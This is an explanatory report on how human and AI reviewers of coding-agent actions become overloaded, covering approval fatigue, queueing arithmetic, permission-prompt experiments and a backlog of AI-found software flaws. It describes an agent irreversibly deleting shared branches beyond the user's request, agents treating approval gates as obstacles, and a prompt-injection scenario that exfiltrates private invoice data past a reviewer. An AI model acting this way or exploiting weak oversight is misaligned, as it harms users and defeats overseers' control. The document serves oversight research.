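# When AI systems propose faster than reviewers can check: throughput limits and approval fatigue

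## What happens when proposals arrive faster than they can be checked

In many AI deployments, one party proposes an action and another must approve it before it takes effect. The *proposer* is the system whose actions or outputs need approval. The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that examines each proposal and approves it, rejects it, or *escalates* it to a more careful or more expensive reviewer. The *approval gate* is the point where the proposer must stop and wait.

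Requiring a reviewer's approval works only if the reviewer can keep up. An AI system can produce commands, code, proofs and plans much faster than a person can read them, and sometimes faster than a second AI system can check them at an acceptable cost. Approvals can then still be required and logged even though hardly anyone is checking the proposals.

### A coding agent that asks first

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a computer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026, the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a click before it runs a command or changes a file.

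Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who reads that command before it runs can refuse it.

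The command doesn't look hostile, though. Anthropic's engineers call this overeager behaviour and find it tricky to catch because it resembles sensible problem-solving that goes one step past what the user allowed. A dangerous proposal can also come from a mistake about what an action will affect, from hidden instructions in a file or web page that hijack the agent (prompt injection), or from a model with goals of its own. The reviewer may have only the same few lines of text to judge by in each case.

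*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the general form of the gate, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human decision-maker, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A recorded decision doesn't prove that the person read the proposal.

Most of a coding agent's actions never need a user's approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine where it can edit project files and run local commands, and it needs permission only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Even this small share of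 actions can add up to many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a developer faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and that users approve 97% of the prompts.

### When AI systems check each other

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setup in which a second AI system replaces the human reviewer. The main agent keeps the same sandbox, approval policy and network limits, so the same actions still need approval. In the snapshot above, the AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer approach, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

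A separate reviewer is useful because the main agent is trained to finish the task and can treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose from what the AI reviewer sees, so that it cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to a person. That person has fewer proposals to review than before, but a larger share of them are difficult.

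Larger designs spread the same roles over several AI systems so that none decides alone. Drexler argues for "open agencies" in place of a single agent that plans and acts by itself. In an open agency, some models generate competing plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen steps. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), AI agents propose actions, a rule-based policy engine decides on them, and a third layer issues permission only after the engine has approved. For example, an agent might propose rerouting network traffic to raise sales while a software deployment is under way. If a policy forbids routing changes during deployments, the engine refuses and the agent has to find another option. *AgentCity* (2026) adopts the constitutional separation of powers: AI agents write the rules, software executes them, humans adjudicate,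 and each branch constrains the other two.

These designs stop one faulty component from acting alone, but they do not by themselves ensure that the component with the veto is fast enough or well enough informed to use it. A rule-based engine easily keeps pace, but it can refuse only what someone thought to write a policy against. A human reviewer can judge new cases, but only as fast as a person can read.

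Adding AI reviewers also improves safety less than adding independent reviewers would. For example, three approvals from reviewers with the same underlying model are worth less than three separate opinions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

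### The power to refuse and the time to use it

Economists described this kind of failure long before coding agents existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior who can overrule a subordinate has formal authority. But if she knows too little to judge his proposal, she does best to approve it, which gives him real authority even though the rules haven't changed.

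Their model makes the mechanism exact. Let $B$ be what the superior gains from her own best choice. She learns enough to identify it with probability $E$, at a cost $g_P(E)$ that rises with effort. The subordinate is informed with probability $e$, and his favourite option gives her, on average, a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The first term covers the cases she has looked into, and the second covers those she approves on trust. If the subordinate's effort is fixed, a small increase in $E$ gains her $B(1 - e\alpha)$ per unit, minus the added cost. If he is always informed and his proposals are worth 97% of the best on average, looking harder can gain her at most 3% of $B$. When she has many such decisions, attention is harder to spare for each, so she looks into fewer of them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the overloaded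 superior "loses effective control and involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor careless, and a more reliable subordinate makes it worse because she gains less by checking him.

Aghion and Tirole's model makes rubber-stamping look better than it is, because it assumes that following an informed subordinate's advice leaves the superior better off, on average, than doing nothing. A coding agent can propose a command that wipes a production database, and one such loss can outweigh the time saved by approving many harmless commands unread. Approving unread can therefore be a bad policy for the organisation, even though it may suit the reviewer at each prompt.

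Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight of AI agents. Reid and colleagues add that saturation can go unnoticed, because review may have stopped working long before a harmful proposal arrives.

### Four causes of weak review

"Overload" and "fatigue" are loosely defined, even in medicine, where researchers have studied ignored computer warnings for decades. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. The vagueness matters because review fails for at least four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

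**Too many items.** *Review capacity* is the number of proposals a reviewer can examine to a stated standard in a given time. The *load ratio* is the number of proposals arriving per day divided by review capacity per day. A reviewer who can properly examine 60 code changes a day and receives 150 has a load ratio of 2.5. When the ratio is above 1, some proposals must wait or go through unread, or each must be read less carefully than the standard requires. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) a day by October 2025. At fifteen minutes each, those would take 25,000 hours of human reading every day, far more than any human team could do.

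A deadline can ruin review even when the load ratio is well below 1, because it can leave too little time for each proposal. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once the document arrives. There are already several examiners for one thesis, so they need an earlier start rather than more examiners.

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, most of them harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two automatic guards. Guard A sends its human reviewer five actions a day, and Guard B sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, Guard B's reviewer is clicking from habit and lets a malicious action through, so Guard B gets a worse result than Guard A despite requesting more human checks.

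The effects of repeated alerts are hard to separate from those of a heavy workload. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to do so using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York whose software showed them reminders about recommended care. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician accepted any of them. Each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a further 10% drop. The clinician's yearly number of visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although it should have if people simply get used to a warning. The drop in acceptance therefore seems to come more from the number of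 reminders per visit and uninformative repeats than from a high yearly number of visits.

The study was observational and counted how often reminders were accepted, not whether the decisions were correct, so clinicians may have been right to ignore some reminders. Tired clinicians also make a different error from tired users, who approve commands rather than dismiss warnings, though both click the option that lets them continue working.

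A proposal may be too hard for a reviewer to judge even when they are rested and have plenty of time. Trębacz and colleagues, writing about Codex, attribute ill-considered approvals to "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". Reid and colleagues describe a version of the problem that expertise alone does not solve. When several agents work together, the reasoning behind an action is spread across their separate records and messages, so a reviewer can follow each step and still not see why the agents took the action. More time may help a little, but a reviewer with different knowledge or a clearer account of what the agents did would help more.

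### Counting the errors

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer is doing. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty or dangerous proposals that the reviewer lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable proposals that the reviewer blocks or flags. (Engineers often write false-negative rate and false-positive rate.)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a week, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are fine. The reviewer blocks 15 of the dangerous ones and lets 5 through, so the miss rate is 5/20, or 25%. The reviewer also blocks 49 of the fine ones, so the false alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even at that rate, about three of every four blocks (49 of the 64) are mistakes, because fine proposals far outnumber dangerous ones.

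If the same reviewer tires and approves everything, the false alarm rate drops to zero and the miss rate rises to 100%. Four times as many dangerous proposals get through, but the approval rate, the figure that software records most easily, rises only from 93.6% to 100%.

A reviewer can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed problems, or the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more misses from their code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers will bypass a slow or noisy check.

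### What an AI reviewer spends

An AI reviewer's scarce resource is computation. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and each token takes computing time and money. The *inference budget* is the computation, usually counted in tokens, that a reviewer may use on a proposal (inference means running a trained model). The amount used can vary widely, as it does in Anthropic's AI reviewer. The first stage writes a single token, a yes or no to blocking the action. A second stage runs only if the answer is yes, and it writes out its reasoning before deciding.

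The *context window* is the largest amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. It has to hold the instructions, the proposal, the surrounding material and the model's own reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues note that most earlier attempts at automatic code review gave the model little beyond the changed lines. This was fast but often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the code.

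When proposals increase, an AI reviewer with a fixed compute budget has less compute for each one, just as a person with a fixed working day has less time. A proposal can also be too hard for either to check. Human reviewers also become less careful with repetition, but this problem applies least to AI reviewers. Anthropic found that its AI reviewer blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had run.

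### The order of the work

Keeping review effective starts with comparing how fast proposals arrive with how fast reviewers can check them. It also requires understanding how people respond to repeated approval requests and how tight deadlines affect their decisions. Whether a reviewer can catch up depends on when checking takes less effort than proposing. A *certificate*, which is evidence submitted with a proposal that lets a reviewer confirm it easily, can reduce that effort. A machine-checkable proof is one example. AI reviewers can take over part of the load, but they have limited compute and are weaker on long material. Someone then has to decide which proposals get a full review, using a method that works despite deliberate flooding and needless complexity. A *rate limit* instead reduces the supply by capping how many proposals a proposer may submit in a given period. The next step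 is to test the review process with a *seeded test*, a known faulty proposal that someone places harmlessly in the review stream to measure whether the reviewer catches it. The last step is to weigh which of these measures the evidence supports and which questions remain open.

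## Comparing the flow of proposals with review capacity

To find its load ratio, a team needs to measure how many proposals reach the approval gate in a day and how long one careful review takes.

### Measuring the load

The count should cover several ordinary weeks and include only proposals that wait for a decision. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, only 720 needed approval, so counting every action would overstate the review load almost fourteenfold. Trębacz and colleagues don't say what period the snapshot covers, so another team could estimate its daily load only by multiplying the 7.2% share by its own daily number of actions. The share also changes with the sandbox settings.

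Fewer approval requests don't always mean less risk. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had written rules that let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox without approval. These users had fewer requests to answer, but the commands they no longer reviewed could do almost anything.

Timing a review requires a standard. The team decides what a reviewer must do before approving, such as reading the whole change and running the tests, and then times reviewers doing exactly that on a sample of real proposals. Times from everyday logs are a poor substitute. Reviewers who are already rushing have short times, and a capacity figure based on those times will look ample. Capacity then follows by division:

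$$\text{review capacity} = \frac{\text{reviewers} \times \text{review minutes per day}}{\text{minutes per careful review}}$$

In an invented example that later sections reuse, an AI system submits 1,000 proposals a day, 10 of which are seriously faulty. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day for review, a total of 3,600 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per proposal. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the team can do 240 a day, and its load ratio is 1,000/240, or about 4.2. Reviewing every proposal carefully would take 42 people.

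### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

A team with a load ratio just below 1 can in theory review every proposal, but proposals may still wait a long time. They arrive irregularly, and reviewers cannot carry unused time from a quiet hour over to a busy one.

Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory, connects the size of a queue to the wait. If $\lambda$ proposals arrive per day and each spends an average of $W$ days between submission and decision, the average number of open proposals is

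$$L = \lambda W.$$

With 200 arrivals a day and 300 open proposals, Little's law gives an average time to a decision of a day and a half. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, order of review or quality of review, as long as the queue is stable over the long run. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a very short queue, so a short wait is not evidence that anyone is checking the proposals.

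Predicting how the wait changes with load takes a more specific model. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review of AI output as a single queue with random arrivals. Let $\mu$ be review capacity per day and $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ the load ratio. Let $c$ be the spread of review times, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. The average wait before a review begins is then

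$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

In the textbook case, most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), which makes $c = 1$. Adding the review itself, which takes $1/\mu$ on average, gives

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

The denominator is the spare capacity, so halving the spare capacity doubles the time to a decision. One reviewer from the running example, working alone with a capacity of 24 proposals a day, would have these averages:

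| Proposals per day | Load ratio | Time to a decision, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 22 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 23 | 0.96 | 6 |
| 24 | 1.00 | grows without limit |

Going from 12 to 18 proposals adds half an hour. Going from 22 to 23 adds three hours, half of the reviewer's day.

When reviewers are near capacity, sharing one queue shortens waits considerably. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the version of the formula for several reviewers, in which the average wait before a review starts is the probability of having to wait divided by the team's total spare capacity. If ten reviewers share 230 proposals a day, their spare capacity is ten a day, and the average wait cannot exceed a tenth of a six-hour review day, or 36 minutes. With ten separate queues of 23, it would be 5 hours and 45 minutes. The comparison assumes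 that any reviewer can judge any proposal. Sharing a queue adds no capacity, so the team with a load ratio of 4.2 would still fall behind.

The wait before review also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the wait would be half as long as in the textbook case. A mixture of typo fixes and thousand-line changes makes it longer.

Bartolucci and Vivo's main concern is rework. Reviewers often have to repair the faults they miss, so weak review can reduce the capacity for review. The total time a proposal takes is its review time plus the expected repair time. Suppose that in the running example 8 of the 10 faults get through each day and each later takes the team five hours to fix. Repairs would use 40 of the team's 60 hours and leave 1.2 minutes to review each new proposal.

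### Four results of overload

When the load ratio stays above 1, reviewers can let the queue grow, skip some proposals, review each one less carefully, or reject some without reading them. In the running example, they have to handle 760 proposals a day in these ways.

Letting the queue grow would leave 3,800 proposals waiting after five days, almost 16 days of review work. This is safe for a coding agent's commands, since nothing runs until someone approves it. It is less safe when the proposal is a repair, because the fault stays in place while the repair waits. A growing queue also rarely lasts, since people under pressure to clear it turn to one of the other three options.

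If reviewers skip 760 proposals at random and let them take effect, about 7.6 of the 10 faulty ones will pass unread, a miss rate of at least 76%. Reviewers can miss far fewer faulty proposals if they choose which ones to skip based on risk.

Giving every proposal 3.6 minutes may catch more faults than reviewing some carefully and skipping the rest, depending on how quickly reviewers notice faults. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that review has diminishing returns. In the simplest version of their formula, a review of $r$ minutes misses a share $e^{-\kappa r}$ of faults, where $\kappa$ is the reviewer's skill. If a 15-minute review catches 90% of faults, a 3.6-minute review catches 42%. Short reviews of everything would then find 4.2 of the 10 faults, against 2.2 for careful reviews of a random 240 proposals. But in this formula the first minute of review catches the most faults. A reviewer who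 needs ten minutes to understand a change will find almost nothing in 3.6, and careful reviews of fewer proposals will catch more. The better choice probably differs between a one-line command and a large code change.

Overload can also lead a conscientious reviewer to both skip some proposals and read others less thoroughly. Bartolucci and Vivo show that, when review time is scarce, a reviewer who weighs that time against the risk of error should examine fewer low-risk proposals and spend less time on the risky ones.

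If the team instead refuses 760 proposals unread, nothing takes effect without a careful review, but it refuses about 752 of the 990 acceptable proposals, a false alarm rate of at least 76%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, requires refusals by capping total review time however many submissions arrive. If submissions keep growing and capacity doesn't, the admitted share shrinks towards zero. In the running example, it would fall from 24% to 12% when submissions doubled, and to 6% when they doubled again. That is a severe loss, but people can see it and argue about who should bear it, whereas a decline in review quality is easy to miss. *SARC* also favours denying actions by default over letting them through when reviewers can't keep up and the team will neither add staff nor escalate fewer actions.

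Queue length alone won't reveal skipped or shallow reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and tracking how long items have been in the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows or pauses the agents.

### The same arithmetic for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer's capacity can be measured in tokens instead of minutes. Suppose a full review uses 50,000 tokens, including the files the model reads and its reasoning, and the daily inference budget is 12 million tokens. Capacity is again 240 proposals a day, and the load ratio is 4.2. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals would leave 12,000 tokens for each, and the same four results are possible.

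Buying AI reviews is easier than hiring 32 more people. Reviewing every proposal in full would take 50 million tokens a day, and many copies of a model can work at once. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the AI system their employer, Salesforce, built to help its reviewers takes up to five minutes to analyse a large code change. At five minutes for each of the 1,000 proposals, four copies running continuously would finish within a day.

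The tighter limit may then be how many escalations people can review. If the ten reviewers in the example handle only what the AI reviewer escalates, they can keep up as long as it escalates fewer than 24% of proposals. But the escalated cases are likely to be the hard ones. If each takes 45 minutes, the team can review 80 a day, and the threshold drops to 8%. *SARC* therefore treats the escalation rule and the number of reviewers as a single decision. In OpenAI's snapshot, 3 of the 720 requests came back to the user, which is far below either threshold. This roughly matches Trębacz and colleagues' statement that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

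### Pull requests in practice

Pull requests give the best public evidence of how organisations respond to overload. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), a review of 50 industry documents, reports that in June 2026 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, counted more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents per month. Much of the data on waiting times comes from companies that sell tools for managing overload.

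One of them is LinearB, which sells engineering analytics. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, and most of the pull requests are probably from 2025. The report's times are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of pull requests took less time.

| Who wrote the pull request | Minutes until a review began | Minutes from then to completion | Lines changed |
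|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent | 1,055 | 382 | 293 |
| A developer using AI | 496 | 194 | 408 |
| A developer without AI | 201 | 252 | 157 |

A first-come queue would delay all three groups equally, so the gap suggests that reviewers leave agents' work until later, perhaps because the changes are larger or, as LinearB suggests, because it is less clear who is responsible for them. The AI-assisted changes were 2.6 times as large as the unassisted ones but took less time once a review had begun. This is consistent with shallower reading, although LinearB measures elapsed time up to the merge (when the change joins the main code), and a reviewer may have spent only a few minutes of that time reading.

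Another analytics seller, Faros AI, compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use across 22,000 developers. Treude and Baltes report its finding that in the high-use periods the median time in review was 5.4 times as long and merges without any review were 31.3% more common. They caution that some merges counted as unreviewed may have been reviewed, because developers increasingly review changes in a conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request.

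*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a different pattern in public GitHub projects, where the median merged pull request from an agent went through faster than the median human one in every month studied. This is compatible with LinearB's long waits, because the comparison excludes pull requests that never merged, and unreviewed changes can merge immediately. Review also became more common as volume rose. Among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

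*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single organisation. It covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Most of the extra changes were merged rather than left in the queue, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

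The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of reviews with comments per person thus behaved like a fixed capacity, and reviewers gave the additional work little more than a click. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid. They also found that bug fixes were no more common than new features shortly after AI-written changes. The AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or the lost comments may have caught little. There may also have been harm that these measures miss, such as outages or code that is hard to maintain.

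Appajodu and Boyapati report that a 30% rise in code volume at Salesforce was enough to produce warning signs: waits lengthened every quarter, while the time spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Treude and Baltes found that the most common response among projects was to restrict who may submit work. The Ghostty terminal project, for example, automatically closes pull requests from anyone not vouched for by a maintainer (a person who looks after the project's code).

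### A backlog of software flaws

AI systems that search for security flaws create a similar load. Each report is a proposal that someone must confirm before anyone writes a fix. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts what its Claude models have found in open-source software and how far each finding has got:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
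| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms and the maintainers are both bottlenecks. The firms had checked 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human checking "the rate limiting step". Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through it. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. For these reports, the maintainers have to do the checking as well as the repair.

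Anthropic's ledger, which tracks individual findings, gives a less favourable count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 marked as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but were not marked fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 counts only findings with that status in the ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

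The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck describes just 15 new fixes between September and November, when the ledger's total rose from 202 to 217. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in September, and that total then rose by 208 to 629. Maintainers were fixing far more than the ledger's status column shows.

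Maintainers were still falling behind. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's figures for 22 May, when 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched. Over the next 164 days, an average of about 21 more flaws were reported each day and about 3 were patched. Comparing these rates does not give a true load ratio, because maintainers also reject some reports, and a patch takes longer than a decision. Even so, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch in November, up from 1,499 in May.

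Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings, although VulnCheck takes the rise as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Removing repeats before submission would have saved maintainers' time. A team measuring its own load should likewise count distinct proposals.

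The unchecked reports can be much weaker than the checked ones. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they examined. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, lead developer Daniel Stenberg had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. VulnCheck counted 19 that were not vulnerabilities, 6 of low severity and 9 still undecided. This is only one project, but each of the 19 took up a maintainer's time. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Since 26 October, according to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, so they no longer need confidential handling.

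## How people respond to repeated approval requests

An estimate of review capacity is accurate only if reviewers keep to the same standard all day. Permission prompts for coding agents are a good way to test this, because the software records every click and researchers can plant a bad command to see who notices.

### One dangerous prompt per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in the same post that announced automatic review as Claude Code's new default. A research vendor ran the sessions in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

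The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, the AI reviewer that replaces the person in automatic mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
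| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers working in these conditions would have been a poor backup for the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116), so they did worst where a second reviewer would have been most useful. A reviewer who saw only a few escalated commands a day might do much better.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more hasty testers from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared.

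The miss rate was already about 83% early on and rose to 95%, so even if fatigue caused the whole increase, it would explain only a small share of the misses.

The setting is one possible explanation. The testers had no project of their own to lose and were there to finish a coding task. People may be more careful with their own files, or less careful because the prompts are more familiar. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of ordinary permission prompts, so the testers probably did react to the command, but weakly.

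Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it reports that business customers who use automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted in a post the next day that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. In its earlier post on automatic mode, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The experiment had no group of such people, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

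Anthropic's records of real work support the experiment's finding. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in automatic mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on what else the safety systems flagged.

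### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches faulty proposals. In the running example, 10 of 1,000 proposals are seriously faulty. Suppose one reviewer refuses all 10, along with 20 acceptable ones, while another refuses 30 acceptable proposals and approves every faulty one. Both approve 97%, but the first misses none of the faulty proposals and the second misses all of them. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, more than either of them. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which proposals were faulty. The experiment with the planted command provided that information, but the ordinary click records do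 not.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the user has become absorbed in something else. Still, a user who rejects a plan may only want a different approach, and unsuitable plans may be far more common than unsuitable commands, so the 36-point gap does not measure lost attention.

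Many users have turned off some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. The approval statistics exclude commands that run without a prompt, so the 97% figure covers only the requests that users still see.

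*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompts didn't reveal what the command would do. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

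*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Approval is therefore not reliable evidence of trust, and a tool that offers to stop asking after several approvals could turn a tired user's clicks into a standing permission.

Developers who carefully read a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, not significantly different from the 67% among the others. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were less careful with approvals.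 Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the habits were self-reported, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will make them read approval prompts.

### Prompts that hide the danger

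People also approve dangerous actions when they are fresh and paying attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions in sessions of about 20 minutes. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the reviewers could not have become inattentive because of a long run of harmless prompts or because danger was rare. Those who saw a conventional prompt still approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

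In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

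Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people increasingly informative prompts:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

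Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging the information better may have helped further, but the range of plausible values included no effect. People took at least twice as long to answer either of the fuller prompts as the short description, and found them more demanding. A reviewer who answers hundreds of prompts a day may not keep reading at that length, so improving the prompts probably also requires sending fewer of them.

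scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that reached outside the task, such as commands that read stored passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. They missed it 64.7% of the time, even though they could see in the log just above the prompt that the script sent data to an outside server. Players also blocked harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear a folder of temporary build files. They were playing for points under time pressure, so the exact rates won't apply to daily work. But players who know that about a third of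 the commands are threats aren't approving them because they believe everything is safe.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

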